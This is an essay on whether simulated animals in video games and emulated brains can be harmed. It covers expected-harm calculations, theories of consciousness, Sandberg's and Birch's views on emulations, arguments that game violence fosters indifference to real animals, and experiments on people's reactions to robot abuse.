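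If learning is what matters, training a character in advance moves most of the harm from play to the studio's training, where the character may be killed thousands of times an hour with nobody watching. Tomasik thinks other things matter too. He imagines an old woman who can no longer learn from reward but still lives by her existing habits. We would still care about her, so he thinks we should care a little about characters that follow fixed rules. But the woman still has the rest of a human brain, including whatever makes things feel good or bad to her, and nobody has shown that the characters have anything similar.

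### Adding up very small harms

Players hurt simulated animals in enormous numbers, and a tiny concern multiplied by an enormous number may be large. The calculation below uses invented figures. Suppose that players commit a billion harmful acts against simulated dogs, that there is a one-in-a-million chance that such dogs feel anything, and that if they do, each act matters one thousandth as much as the same act against a real dog. Then

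1,000,000,000 × 1/1,000,000 × 1/1,000 = 1

so the expected harm equals that of hurting one real dog. Changing the chance alone gives very different answers.

| Chance that the simulated dogs feel anything | Expected harm, in real dogs |
|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000,000 | 0.001 |

Nobody has evidence favouring one of these rows over another. A person who feels sure that simulated dogs have no feelings could choose any of the three probabilities, and that choice determines whether the estimated harm is trivial or scandalous. Tomasik acknowledges this weakness in his own estimates. He suggests that a fruit fly matters thousands of times more than a learning program per learning event, and says that he made the number up.

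An expected harm of one dog hurt also doesn't show how the risk is spread. All the simulated dogs run on the same sort of code, so either they all feel something or none of them does. In the middle row, there is a one-in-a-million chance that the billion acts did as much harm as hurting a million real dogs, and otherwise they hurt nobody. Many people are unwilling to let such a remote possibility guide what they do, since someone could justify almost any sacrifice by naming a large enough catastrophe. *Sacrificing Humans for Insects and AI* (Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2025) raises a related worry in its title: if the beings in question are numerous enough, such calculations could put them ahead of people.

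Another dispute is whether very small harms add up at all. Some philosophers think that no number of pinpricks is as bad as torture, which suggests ignoring any harm below some threshold. Tomasik replies that it matters whether we apply the threshold before or after multiplying the harm by the creature's weight. Suppose an injury has an intensity of 90 on the creature's own scale, the creature has a weight of 0.001, and the threshold is 10. If we apply the threshold first, the injury exceeds it and counts for 0.09, so a billion such injuries add up to 90 million. If we apply the weight first, we get 0.09, which is below the threshold, so a billion such injuries add up to nothing.

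Tomasik prefers to compare how bad harms are for the character itself before weighting them. In his view, being shot is far worse for a character than a pinprick, because the character would give up almost anything to avoid it if it could make such a choice. This is reasonable for a real insect, whose pain, if it has any, may be intense even though its mind is simple. It assumes a good deal for a game character, because it relies on what the character would want if it were much cleverer than it is.

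He does not conclude that people should give up games. He notes that the number of people playing limits the number of game characters, and he considers insects a far more serious concern. The more plausible use of the calculation is to show what would have to change for simulated animals to become important. The number of harmful acts is already large, so the animals' importance depends almost entirely on whether they can feel.

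### The objection that feeling needs a living body

On one view, simulated animals cannot be harmed because only living things feel. The neuroscientist Anil Seth prominently defends a version of this view. An animal must keep its temperature, blood sugar and much else within narrow limits or it will die, and feelings are part of how its brain monitors and regulates them. Pain matters to a dog because its body can be damaged. A dog in a game has no body to maintain. Its health can drop to zero and return to full when the player reloads, and the computer keeps running whatever happens to the dog.

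Another version concerns what brains are made of. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, reports the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum's suggestion that consciousness may depend on how neurons turn electrical signals into chemical ones and back. If it does, a program that copied only which neurons fire and when would leave out something consciousness requires. Shores (2011), in *Misbehaving Machines*, similarly questions whether digital copies would capture continuous and noisy processes in the brain.

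Tomasik finds this the least plausible theory of consciousness. He objects that we don't understand consciousness, and that brain chemistry only seems to explain it. He also says that a machine running the same algorithms as a human brain would be just as puzzled about its own consciousness as we are, and that if he had befriended it, he would care about it whatever it was made of.

His complaint has some force, since nobody has explained why chemistry should produce feelings, but the same is true of algorithms. Defenders of biology can point out that the only things we are confident can feel are living things. That is weaker evidence than it seems, because until recently only living things could do arithmetic or recognise a face. Still, it is a fair reason to think a simulated dog is less likely to feel than a newly discovered animal that behaved the same way.

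### The objection that simulated pain is not pain

A second objection is that even if a program could copy everything in a dog's brain, the copy would feel nothing, just as a simulated fire burns nothing. The argument over whether Norns are alive depended on a similar comparison, with a railway. Such comparisons are most persuasive when a process has a physical product, as fire does, because even an exact description of heat is not hot.

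In reply, Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes brain emulation, suggests that anyone who wants a simulated fire to give off heat can add an infrared lamp. Similarly, if consciousness is a pattern of electrical spikes, engineers can build a simulation out of something that produces the same pattern, such as transistors.

This concedes more than the foundation may intend. An ordinary computer running a model of a brain doesn't produce the brain's pattern of electrical spikes. It stores numbers that represent spikes and updates them one batch at a time, and the currents in its chips look nothing like those in a brain. If the physical pattern is what matters, a simulated dog on a home computer lacks it and would need special hardware to have it. Anyone who argues that the dog on the home computer can be harmed has to say that the physical pattern doesn't matter, and that it is enough for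 the stored numbers to affect one another as the neurons do. This is functionalism again, which somebody convinced by the fire comparison will not accept.

### Consciousness as a requirement

People can also reject Tomasik's conclusion without taking a side in the arguments about biology or fire, by holding that only conscious beings can suffer and that present game characters are not conscious. Tomasik often hears the criticism that game characters do not monitor their own states in the way that would give them experiences.

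Tomasik answers with the psychologist Klaus Scherer's account of emotion, which has five components. They include evaluating an event, preparing to act and expressing a reaction, and only one of the five is the monitoring that gives rise to a subjective feeling. Tomasik asks why only that one should matter, which seems to him like saying that only the manager counts in a team of employees. The comparison is unfair because we care about the employees as people who can suffer, and whether the unmonitored parts of an emotion can suffer is the question in dispute.

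His other example is better. If a patient's brain hemispheres have been disconnected and only the right one sees an object, she says she sees nothing, yet her left hand reaches for it. It would be rash to conclude that the right hemisphere is unconscious just because it cannot speak. But the example shows only that a being can have experiences it cannot report, not that a game dog has any experiences.

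In *Reality+* (2022), David Chalmers holds that a simulated being matters morally if and only if it is conscious, and that harming a conscious one can be as wrong as harming a being of flesh and blood. He thinks the characters in today's games are almost certainly not conscious, so a player who kills one does not wrong it. He disagrees with Tomasik about the present, but their views largely agree about a future in which simulated animals are conscious.

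Chalmers argues that artificial systems could be conscious by asking us to imagine replacing the neurons in a brain one at a time with artificial parts that do the same job. Because each part responds to its neighbours exactly as the neuron did, behaviour stays the same throughout. If consciousness faded along the way, someone halfway through would insist that she was in vivid pain and be badly wrong, although nothing had gone wrong with her thinking. Chalmers finds this much harder to believe than that consciousness remains. An opponent such as Mandelbaum can reply that no artificial part could do everything a neuron does. Even if the argument works, it applies only to systems that reproduce what a brain's neurons do, so it strongly supports the case for consciousness in a brain emulation but not in a Goomba or even a Norn.

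### Sandberg's rule for emulated animals

Anders Sandberg's *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014) considers what we would owe to a software copy of a brain. Sandberg, a philosopher who once worked on computer models of neural networks, told Live Science's *Uploading the Mind* that as he switched off his office computer one evening, he realised he was deleting a neural network and wondered whether he was killing something. He decided that the network was simpler than the chemical networks inside the bacteria he was treading on, but that a sufficiently complex one might be worth caring about.

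Like Zanichelli and colleagues, Sandberg calls a model an emulation only if it shares the internal causal structure of the original. As Chomanski reports, Sandberg acknowledges that brain emulation depends on several unproven assumptions. Some are philosophical, such as functionalism and the claim that minds do not need living tissue. Others are practical, such as the assumption that scientists can detect the features of the brain that matter and ignore what happens at smaller scales.

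Sandberg proposes giving emulations the benefit of the doubt. BioEdge's *Great suffering software!* quotes his rule that we should treat each one as something that "could have the same mental properties as the original system". He expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he offers a policy for people who don't know, without claiming that an emulated mouse feels pain when somebody pinches its tail. Under this policy, an experiment too cruel to carry out on a mouse should also be off limits for an emulated mouse.

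The policy is attractive partly because it can be easy to follow. Sandberg told Live Science that researchers could give emulated animals virtual painkillers or leave out the pain systems altogether. A laboratory studying pain could not do this without spoiling its experiment, but a game studio could. If the designers still wanted an emulated dog to whimper, they would have to script it.

Death is less straightforward, because an emulation can be restored from a backup. Sandberg considers death bad because it may involve suffering and because it permanently ends a being's experience and identity. A restored emulation loses only what happened since the copy was made, and he calls this a partial death that does not seem as bad. Reloading a saved game would likewise undo an emulated dog's death and erase its memory of being kicked, but the dog would still have felt the kick. Emulations are also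 unusually easy to mistreat, because anyone with access to the computer can copy, alter or delete them.

Sandberg's rule gives no protection to most simulated animals, and it shouldn't. A scripted dog may look like a dog, but it isn't a copy of any dog's brain, so there is no original whose mental properties it might share. Under the rule, any doubt about whether the original deserves protection also applies to its emulation, so an emulated dog would be protected as dogs are, but an emulated worm might get no protection because worms may not deserve any.

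### Birch on worms, and how far the copies have come

Jonathan Birch discusses the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons, in his book *The Edge of Sentience* (2024). According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in AI*, he began to take artificial sentience seriously when he learned about OpenWorm, a project that aims to copy the worm's nervous system in software. Somebody had loaded a version of the model into a Lego robot, which behaved somewhat like a worm. In IEEE Spectrum's *Worry About Sentient AI*, Birch calls emulating an animal's nervous system the most obvious route to a sentient machine, and he worries that we might create one long before we notice.

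Birch uses the term "sentience candidate" for a system that we have some reason to think may be sentient. He doesn't include *C. elegans*, as SelfAwarePatterns notes, but considers it a priority for investigation. In his book, insects do count as sentience candidates. A good copy of a fly would therefore be more troubling than a good copy of a worm, although the worm is much easier to copy. He also argues that regulation should anticipate the technology, taking account of machines that people may plausibly build as well as those they already have.

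The Lego robot is weak evidence that anyone has copied a worm's mind. Backing away from a wall looks worm-like, but a few lines of code can produce the same behaviour, and a Norn has about three times as many neurons as the worm. *An integrative data-driven model simulating C. elegans brain, body and environment interactions* (Zhao et al., 2024) went further by linking a detailed model of worm neurons to a simulated body in a three-dimensional world. The simulated worm zigzagged toward an attractive target, as a real worm does. This result is about movement and doesn't show whether the model reproduces whatever a worm has in place of feelings, if it has anything.

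The most informative work on the fly is *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu et al., 2024), which uses identical settings for every neuron. When Shiu and colleagues activated the simulated cells that detect sugar, activity spread through the wiring map to the cells that make a fly extend its mouthparts. They then tested some of the model's predictions by using light to switch on the corresponding neurons in living flies, and found good agreement. So a wiring map with very crude neurons can predict part of how a fly starts to feed. But the connections in the model never change strength, so the simulated fly cannot learn from being hurt. The model also leaves out most of the slow chemical signals that change a living fly's state.

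Eon Systems' claim to have emulated a whole fly goes much further, but outsiders could not check it without the part the company withheld, and a video of a fly walking is open to the same doubt as the Lego robot. The published papers are better evidence, and they describe partial models that predict particular behaviours. None of these simulated worms and flies yet meets Sandberg's definition of an emulation, because too much of the original animal's causal structure is missing.

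His rule does not say how to treat a partial copy, but it seems sensible to consider which parts have been copied. A model of the step from tasting sugar to extending the mouthparts reproduces something a fly might do without feeling anything. A model that reproduced how injury changes a fly's later behaviour, through the same cells and chemicals as in the animal, would give more cause for concern, even if it could not walk. The punishment signal in the *Doom* program probably hurts nothing, because the present model is so crude, but it would be the first thing to leave out of a much better copy.

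## Whether harming game animals encourages disregard for real ones

The dogs and deer in current games probably feel nothing, so a case against hurting them has to rest mainly on indirect reasons. Simon Coghlan, a philosopher at the University of Melbourne, and his colleague Lucy Sparrow appeal to the interests of real animals. In a paper published online in 2020 and in print in 2021, they defend the "digital animal intuition", their name for the belief that violence against game animals is more troubling than violence against game humans.

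The belief looks odd at first, because most people think killing a person is far worse than killing a deer, and in a game neither really dies. Players also disagree about it. In *You wouldn't hit a dog, so why kill one in Minecraft?*, a summary for general readers, Coghlan and Sparrow (2020) quote a player who tries to shoot riders off their horses so that the horses survive, and another who kills humans in games all the time and sees no reason to care about animals.

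### Coghlan and Sparrow's argument

The argument begins with how people treat real animals. It has five steps:

1. People mistreat real animals on a huge scale, and society mostly approves or looks away.
2. Games usually present animals as disposable, as things to kill for fun, materials or trophies.
3. A portrayal that agrees with what society already accepts is more likely to reinforce it than a portrayal that runs against strong norms is to weaken those norms.
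4. Norms against killing people are strong, and norms against killing animals are weak.
5. So game violence against animals has some potential to make players more indifferent to real animals, and it is more likely to have such an effect than game violence against humans is.

As evidence of mistreatment, Coghlan and Sparrow point to factory farms, ships on which many exported animals suffer or die, and the killing of unwanted pets. They accept that respect for animals is growing, but slowly, and they think many people ignore these practices.

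The claim about games is also easy to support. In the fantasy game *Dragon Age: Inquisition*, the player's companions approve or disapprove of many of the player's actions, but they do not react when the player harms a wild animal that posed no threat. *Animal Eyes*, an essay on how game animals look back at the player, describes them as often scenery, sometimes resources, occasionally characters and rarely protagonists.

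The claim about reinforcement is the hardest to establish. It is somewhat plausible, because a joke about a group everyone already looks down on probably does more damage than the same joke about a group everyone respects. But existing disregard could also reduce the harm, because if most people already give no thought to pigs, a game that treats pigs as raw material has little concern left to erode.

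The argument is also stronger for pigs, fish and deer than for dogs. Fishing, hunting deer and slaughtering pigs are legal and ordinary, so a game that rewards them goes along with what society accepts. Kicking a dog is a crime in many countries, and a player who does it in a game knows that most people would be appalled to see it done to a real dog. But a kicked dog probably upsets more players than a hooked fish. If Coghlan and Sparrow are right, players who feel the intuition have reason to worry about game animals, but they may be worrying about dogs when they should worry more about pigs, fish and deer.

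They claim only that much of this violence has at least some potential, perhaps small, to contribute to indifference to animals and their routine mistreatment. The effect they fear is probably more like a shopper thinking a little less about how a chicken lived. They do not predict that someone who shoots a game deer will go on to hurt a dog. They also acknowledge that nobody has conclusive evidence that violent games cause antisocial attitudes toward people.

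Their recommendations are also modest, and they do not want anyone to ban or boycott the games. They would like scientists to study whether games affect respect for animals, and players to notice how games portray animals. They suggest that designers depict animals in ways that encourage respect, or at least don't undermine it. One example they give is *Red Dead Redemption*, where players lose honour points for killing their horse.

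In The Veterinarian's *Vet Ethics* column (2021), Coghlan also suggested that designers could give animals more personality or let players see the world from an animal's point of view. One game he mentions follows a hedgehog called Leo, and a commentator reported that it made students think about what Leo's life was like. These changes are meant to make players less inclined to kick a simulated dog, without making it harder to do.

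### Rules and rewards in hunting games

The step about disposable animals does not depend on how bloody a game is. In *Hunting, Killing, Crafting*, Van Ooijen (2019) examines the rules of open-world games, in which players roam a large landscape and choose what to do. He draws on the game scholar Ian Bogost's idea of procedural rhetoric, which holds that a game models some part of the world with rules, and that the choice of rules amounts to a claim about how that part works.

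In the shooter *Far Cry 3*, the player kills an animal, skins it and makes the pelt into a pouch that holds more ammunition. Under these rules an animal is a supply of parts, and a player who wants better equipment has to kill. The game can therefore present animals as existing for human use without any character saying so.

Gore can even work against this message. When the player skins an animal in *Far Cry 3*, blood splatters across the screen and the character often makes sounds of disgust. Van Ooijen thinks this may remind players that leather comes from a body much like their own. In *The Sims 3*, a much gentler game about family life, meat grows on bushes, which van Ooijen thinks hides the connection between meat and a living animal.

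Penalties can also convey a message about harming animals. In the western *Red Dead Redemption*, players may shoot wild animals freely, but killing an animal that belongs to somebody is a crime that earns the player a bounty. The bounty is three dollars for a dog, five for a horse, twenty for cattle and forty for a harmless person. The game protects the dog as its owner's property, and the size of the bounty has nothing to do with the dog's pain. *Fallout: New Vegas* instead bases its penalty on the animal's behavior. Killing a passive or friendly animal lowers the player's karma score, but killing an aggressive one does not.

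Both penalties are design friction that might stop a player from shooting a dog. But if van Ooijen is right about how rules carry meaning, players learn from the bounty that dogs are belongings, and from the karma score that harmless creatures deserve to be left alone. A designer who adopted a penalty for Coghlan and Sparrow's reasons would therefore need to consider what it seems to punish as well as how often it stops players from harming animals in the game.

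Van Ooijen also finds a sharp distinction between people and animals. In *Fallout 3*, a dead human yields money, weapons and armour, while a dead animal yields meat. The developers of *Assassin's Creed III* planned to let players scalp human enemies, but dropped the idea after reading about the history of scalping, because the director thought it would start to feel tasteless. Players of the finished game still skin animals, though the hero kneels beside each one and gives thanks. Van Ooijen regards this ritual as a way of making the killing acceptable.

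In *Red Dead Redemption*, every species except the buffalo comes back, however many animals a player shoots. Twenty buffalo graze the Great Plains, and a player has no reason to expect that they won't be replaced too. When the last one dies, the game awards an achievement called "Manifest Destiny", after the nineteenth-century belief that Americans had a mission to settle the continent. The ecologist Steve Stanley wrote that many players were shocked to discover that the buffalo were gone for good.

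A fixed number of animals does not produce this effect by itself. *Grand Theft Auto IV* has 200 diseased pigeons to find and shoot, and after the last one the player sees a message celebrating a cleaner city. Those players knew what they were doing from the start, and many enjoyed ticking off the list. The buffalo surprised people because players had learned earlier in that game to shoot without thinking about it.

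Van Ooijen's analysis is good evidence of what the rules reward, but he interprets games and does not measure players' attitudes. Someone who shoots fifty boar to make pouches may come away thinking of boar as raw material. She may also learn only that making pouches in this game requires killing boar, just as chess players sacrifice pawns without thinking any less of foot soldiers. Boar in a modern game look and move far more like real boar than pawns do like soldiers, so the comparison with chess doesn't remove the worry. It does show that we cannot infer a player's attitudes from the rules.

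### Kant's dog and the character of the player

Long before video games, Kant worried that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. In his lectures on ethics, he gave the example of a man who has his dog shot because it is too old to work. Kant thought the harm could spread because animals resemble us. He saw a dog's long service as something like human loyalty, so a man who responds to it by having the dog shot gets used to being ungrateful.

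Applying Kant's argument to games adds a step. Hurting a simulated dog would have to harden the player toward real dogs, and that hardness would then have to spread to people. Either step might fail. Coghlan and Sparrow need only the first, because they think real animals matter for their own sake. Their argument is therefore less likely to fail than Kant's, although it is less useful for persuading someone who cares only about people.

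The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh uses the "Kantian dog" to ask whether we might owe social robots some consideration, as Kant thought we should be considerate to dogs, without supposing that robots have any interests. He argues that a robot can have such indirect standing under certain conditions because people form social ties with it, feel for it, play along with it, and sometimes doubt whether it is only a thing. Much of this also applies to simulated animals.

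On this approach, a dog that has followed a player through forty hours of a story would have a stronger claim to protection than one that appears on a street corner for two seconds, though the same code might run both. This matches how many players feel, but it makes the dog's protection depend on each player's attachment to it. The same kick would be objectionable from a player who is fond of the dog and harmless from one who never noticed it, which gives little guidance to a designer who has to write one rule for everybody.

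Virtue ethicists object to enjoying simulated cruelty regardless of what the player does afterwards. The philosopher Matt McCormick argued in 2001 that Aristotle's ethics best explains what is wrong with violent games, because it concerns what sort of person the player is or is becoming.

The philosopher Christopher Bartel makes a similar claim using photographs. A man who burns a photograph of his grandfather to clear out a cupboard does nothing wrong. If he burns it out of spite, his attitude toward his grandfather is open to criticism, even though the photograph feels nothing. Bartel applies this to *Red Dead Redemption 2*, in which players can meet a woman campaigning for the vote. Some players posted videos of themselves beating her unconscious, with titles that made clear they enjoyed attacking a feminist. Bartel holds that their contempt was real even though the beating was fictional.

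The comparison is harder to apply to a simulated dog. The photograph shows a particular man and the campaigner represents a real political movement, but a game dog need not represent anything. A player may kick it because he hates dogs, because he wants to see whether it yelps, or by accident. AntiNorn said he tortured Norns to liven up a community that had grown dull, so his target was arguably the other players. Bartel's test requires us to know why a person did it, and we can rarely tell from what happens on screen.

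Bartel also excuses players who have a practical purpose. When a reader asked about someone who reluctantly kills a saintly character to get a rare item, he replied that this was not objectionable, since the player had no vicious attitude. By the same reasoning, a player who shoots a deer for its pelt does nothing objectionable. Yet Coghlan and Sparrow worry about players treating deer as a supply of pelts. Real animals suffer much more often because people are indifferent and want something from them than because people hate them. Bartel's argument therefore condemns only the rare sadist and not the ordinary hunter, who is Coghlan and Sparrow's main concern.

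Even if cruelty to a simulated dog can show vice, kindness to one may not show virtue. In his work on robots, the philosopher Robert Sparrow (not Coghlan's co-author) argues that a person who enjoys tormenting a lifelike machine reveals something bad about himself, but that being kind to one reveals nothing especially good. He reasons that virtue requires practical wisdom, the ability to see what a situation calls for, and that someone who comforts a machine for the machine's sake has misread the situation. Cruelty requires no such insight, because relishing the look of suffering is bad enough.

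This argument is persuasive as a claim about what an act shows. A man who feeds a simulated dog every day and lets his real one go hungry is not kind to animals. But a child might learn to feed a dog gently by practising on a simulated one, even if the practice earns her no moral credit. Robert Sparrow's asymmetry is compatible with that, and so with Coghlan's hope that sympathetic games could do some good. The players who downloaded tortured Norns and nursed them back to health are harder to judge. On this view they showed the Norns no kindness, but many of them believed that the Norns could suffer, and being mistaken about a creature's feelings does not obviously mean that they lacked kindness.

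### The gamer's dilemma

In 2009 the philosopher Morgan Luck pointed out a difficulty for anyone who defends violent games on the ground that nobody gets hurt. Tillson (2018), in *Is It Distinctively Wrong to Simulate Doing Wrong?*, sets it out as three claims that cannot all be true:

- Murder in a game is permissible.
- There is no relevant moral difference between murder in a game and the sexual abuse of a child in a game.
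- The sexual abuse of a child in a game is impermissible.

No real person suffers when a player commits murder or child sexual abuse in a game, so a defence of the first seems to cover the second as well. Most replies try to find a moral difference between the two. Bartel, for instance, argued that a game depicting such abuse is itself child pornography, whereas a game depicting murder is not a murder.

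A similar puzzle arises if we replace the child abuse in Luck's puzzle with the torture of a dog. Many people who happily shoot humans in games would recoil from torturing a game dog, though neither can feel anything. In one respect this is stranger than Luck's puzzle, because murder and child abuse are both among the gravest real crimes, but most people consider killing a human worse than hurting a dog. Their reactions to the games reverse that ranking.

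Part of the explanation may be that the two acts differ in more than species. The human is typically an armed enemy who shoots back, while the dog is helpless and has done nothing. The player who shot riders and spared their horses may have been responding to that. Much of the difference seems to disappear if the player tortures a bound human prisoner and a tied-up dog for fun. That would suggest that people object mainly to cruelty against the innocent and defenceless, and that game animals are more often in that position than game humans.

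Coghlan and Sparrow would attribute the difference to the weak norms that protect real animals. This cannot be the whole answer to Luck, because the norms that protect children are about as strong as any we have, yet abusing a child in a game seems worse than committing murder in one. Coghlan's column adds that animals, like children and minority groups, are more vulnerable than most humans, and suggests that vulnerability may be why games often don't let players single out children for violence. Vulnerability explains both the animal case and the child case. It also applies equally well to dogs and pigs, which the argument from weak norms does not.

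Tillson gives up the claim that murder in a game is permissible. He holds that directing a character to do wrong is disrespectful whatever its effects, so the player always has some moral reason not to do it, though other considerations may outweigh that reason. He extends this to all killing, including killing invented aliens and zombies. If he is right, shooting a game deer probably needs some justification too. But it is hard to say whom the player disrespects when no actual deer is involved, and a reader who finds nothing wrong with shooting zombies has good reason to doubt the principle.

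### What experiments have measured

Only a few experiments have studied violence against game animals. In *Killing Non-Human Animals in Video Games*, Chittaro and Sioni (2012) used a version of Whac-a-Mole in which players hit insects as they popped up. They also built a nonviolent but otherwise identical version, so that any difference in the results would come from the violence.

Chittaro and Sioni asked players to mark on a grid how pleasant and how aroused they felt. They also recorded facial muscle activity, skin conductance, heart rate and the pulse in the blood vessels. Someone desensitised to violence should show weaker reactions to it on these measures. Chittaro and Sioni did not find the desensitisation that earlier studies had reported for violent games. The players' ratings also suggested that removing the violence might make the game less enjoyable, a drawback designers would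 have to consider.

The result is a poor test of Coghlan and Sparrow's claim. As Chittaro and Sioni stressed, people accept violence against pests and sometimes encourage it, so players had little sensitivity to lose. Killing a simulated dog might have a different effect. Heart rate during or after a game also provides almost no evidence about whether a player will later buy eggs from caged hens.

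Researchers know much more about violence against human characters in games, though they still disagree about it. Borrego-Ruiz and Borrego (2025), in *Adolescent Aggression*, reviewed research on violent games and teenagers and concluded that studies generally link the games to less empathy and weaker reactions to violence. They also found many small samples, studies that left out girls, and studies that measured playing and aggression only once. A single measurement cannot show whether violent games make teenagers aggressive or aggressive teenagers choose them.

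Children and Screens' *Video Gaming and Youth Research at a Glance* (2026) likewise calls the research mixed. Some of it suggests a stronger link for some young people, such as boys who were already aggressive in their relationships or who live in high-conflict families. A much larger pooled analysis of 153 earlier studies, described in Scimex's *Social media and video games linked to poorer health and development*, linked gaming to higher aggression. But it covered video games in general, so it doesn't show whether the violence in them was responsible.

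Some studies that follow children over time find a link between violent games and aggression, but it is small. A typical estimate of the correlation, after allowing for other influences, is about 0.08. Squaring that figure gives 0.0064, so differences in violent gaming would account for less than one per cent of the differences in aggression. An effect this small can still matter across millions of players, but a flaw in the measurements could also produce or conceal it.

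Whether a study finds a link between violent video games and aggression can depend on how the data are analyzed. *The Question of Violent Video Games and Aggression* (2025) reanalyzes the data from a well-known 2019 study by Przybylski and Weinstein, which had found no link. The 2025 paper scored the violence in the games differently, controlled for a different set of factors, and found one.

*Best Practice Procedures in Longitudinal Research of Violent Media Effects* (2026) re-examines a 2024 study by Lacko and colleagues, which had also reported no significant effect on aggression. The new analysis separated differences between people from changes within each person over time. People who played more violent games than others were clearly more aggressive, but when a person played more violent games than usual, they tended to be less aggressive.

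Comparing each person with themselves over time is more relevant here because it removes lasting differences such as temperament or family. This comparison did not support the claim that violent games increase aggression. But in the same analysis, playing more than usual was followed by a drop in cognitive empathy (the ability to work out what others feel) and no change in affective empathy (sharing those feelings).

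Experiments on empathy and desensitisation are no more conclusive. Roy and Coll, in *Empathy*, discuss a study in which men with little gaming experience played a violent game for a few weeks. Their brains and behaviour responded to other people's pain as before. However, the game lacked much of the story and emotional involvement of popular titles, and laboratory tests of empathy may not predict how people behave elsewhere. *Kill the Enemy*, a review of research on children and violent games, cites some studies in which players' bodies or brains reacted less to violence and others that found no difference.

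Even conclusive findings about aggression toward people would not settle the question about animals. Coghlan and Sparrow fear indifference to real animals, and a person can eat factory-farmed meat every day without being aggressive. Their claim could be true or false whether or not violent games make people more violent, so most of the existing evidence neither supports nor undermines it.

No study appears to have measured how people who harm simulated animals later treat real ones. The nearest study, Emmerich's *Playing for a Better Future* (2024), used two commercial games with animal heroes to test whether taking an animal's perspective would improve players' attitudes. It measured implicit attitudes, the quick associations people make without reflecting, in 78 participants. These associations are only indirect evidence of how people behave. To test Coghlan and Sparrow's claim, researchers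 would have to randomly assign people to play a hunting game or the same game without the killing, then record behavior that affects real animals, such as what food the players buy or how much they give to a shelter.

### Fiction, and the charge that the argument proves too much

The most common objection is that players know the difference between a game and life. Coghlan concedes that the evidence for violent games causing violent acts is weak or at least strongly contested, and that setting fire to a virtual animal does not hurt it. But he argues that the portrayal of a deer can affect how players think about deer even when they know it is unreal. Companies pay for advertisements, for example, because they can influence people who know they are staged.

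Players who repeat a violent game come to feel less guilty about what they do in it. Matthew Grizzard offered two possible explanations (University at Buffalo, 2016), though his study did not establish which is correct. Repeated play may dull players' response to everything that would normally make them feel guilty, or experienced players may learn to see games differently from other people, so that a death in a game no longer seems like something to feel guilty about. General dulling would give Coghlan and Sparrow more reason to worry, but if players have only learned to see games as games, a veteran who shoots simulated deer without guilt may still be as upset as anyone by an injured deer at the roadside.

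A reader of Bartel's essay raised a version of the same objection against the argument from character. The reader suspected that burning a photograph of Martin Luther King seems wrong because we picture somebody doing it in public, as a threat, and that doing it alone might not be wrong. Bartel answered that the public burner has done two bad things, but that the private one is still guilty of the attitude. This seems right about hatred, but it helps less with game animals because, as another reader noted, people exaggerate their feelings in games for fun. A player who cackles over a fallen simulated dog may be playing a villain.

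The other common objection is that the argument would condemn most games. Players of action games kill hundreds of simulated people, and if a slight potential for harm made a game wrong, few games would be acceptable. Tillson largely accepts this consequence, though he thinks the reasons against simulated killing can be outweighed. Coghlan and Sparrow can avoid it, because their argument depends on how society treats the real counterparts of a game's victims. Players have learned that murdering commuters is wrong, but much of what they have learned about deer agrees with a game in which they shoot deer for their pelts.

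The reply works for games but raises the same question about cookery programmes, leather shops and fishing holidays, which also present animals as things to use and involve real ones. If a hunting game gives us a reason to object, a television chef who roasts a chicken gives us a stronger one. Coghlan and Sparrow could accept that, since they object much more to the treatment of real animals than to games. Still, a potential for harm that is slight, unmeasured and no greater than that of a cookery programme might persuade a designer to reconsider rewarding players for killing deer, but it would be a poor reason for a shop to refuse to sell the game.

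## Experiments in which people hurt artificial creatures

Coghlan and Sparrow worry about what players come to think of real animals over months or years. Psychologists and roboticists have mostly studied what people feel and do in the few minutes when an artificial creature seems to suffer. They have shown people videos of someone tormenting a robot, given them a mallet to hit one with, and let them kill small worms on a screen by clicking.

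Many of these experiments used robots, which people can physically choke or hit. The robots need not be more advanced than the creatures in games. A toy dinosaur that cries when someone squeezes its neck is playing a scripted reaction, as a game dog does when it yelps. The results are therefore relevant to simulated animals if people respond to a creature on a screen roughly as they do to a physical one. Whether they do is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

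### The robot dinosaur Pleo

Pleo is a toy dinosaur, made by Ugobe, that moves and makes noises when people handle it. In 2013 Kate Darling, who studies the law and ethics of robots, ran a workshop with Hannes Gassert at the LIFT conference. They let people spend time with several Pleos and then asked them to torture and "kill" the toys. Robohub reported that the participants found this surprisingly difficult and killed only one.

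The workshop was a demonstration and had no comparison groups, such as people told to destroy the dinosaurs on first meeting them or people told to destroy a silent toy. The participants' reluctance may therefore have come from the time they had spent with the Pleos, the way the toys behaved, or an ordinary dislike of smashing a working object in front of other people.

Darling used the workshop to support an argument about the law. If society protects animals because people are attached to them, regardless of what the animals can feel, it may want to protect social robots too. This reason is indirect and depends on a doubtful claim about animals. People are attached to dogs, but they also believe that dogs suffer, and laws against cruelty would be hard to explain without that belief.

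Rosenthal-von der Pütten, Krämer and colleagues (2012), in *An Experimental Study on Emotional Reactions Towards a Robot*, tested whether getting to know a Pleo, a robot dinosaur, affects people's emotional reactions to how it is treated. Some participants first played with a Pleo for ten minutes, while others had never seen one before. Everyone then watched two videos, one of a person treating the robot kindly and one of a person torturing it. According to Scientific American's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots*, forty people watched the videos, and the robot cried and choked when abused and purred and babbled when treated with affection.

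The viewers were more physiologically aroused during the torture video than during the friendly one. Afterwards they also reported more negative feelings and fewer positive ones, and they expressed concern for the robot. The ten minutes of play made no difference.

Because each person watched both videos, the difference cannot be due to one group being more sensitive than the other. The bodily measure is harder to interpret, because choking noises put people on edge whatever their source, and arousal alone does not distinguish pity from alarm or disgust. The viewers' own reports help with that, although people may also report the feelings they think a decent person would have. The play session lasted only ten minutes, and forty people may be too few to reveal a modest effect. The result is a reason to doubt that brief bonding explains what happened in the workshop, but it is little evidence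 about a player who has kept a simulated dog for a year.

Menne and Schwab (2018), in *Faces of Emotion*, filmed people's faces to try to avoid the problem of polite answers. They showed 62 people a video of either the friendly treatment of a Pleo or the torture, and coded each facial muscle movement using a standard system. People who watched the torture lowered their brows more often, a movement common in anger and sadness. Their reported feelings also differed in the same direction as in the 2012 study, which replicates that part of the earlier result with a larger sample. However, the muscle that pulls up the corners of the mouth was active in both groups. A smile during the torture video may have been amusement or unease, and the coding does not distinguish between them.

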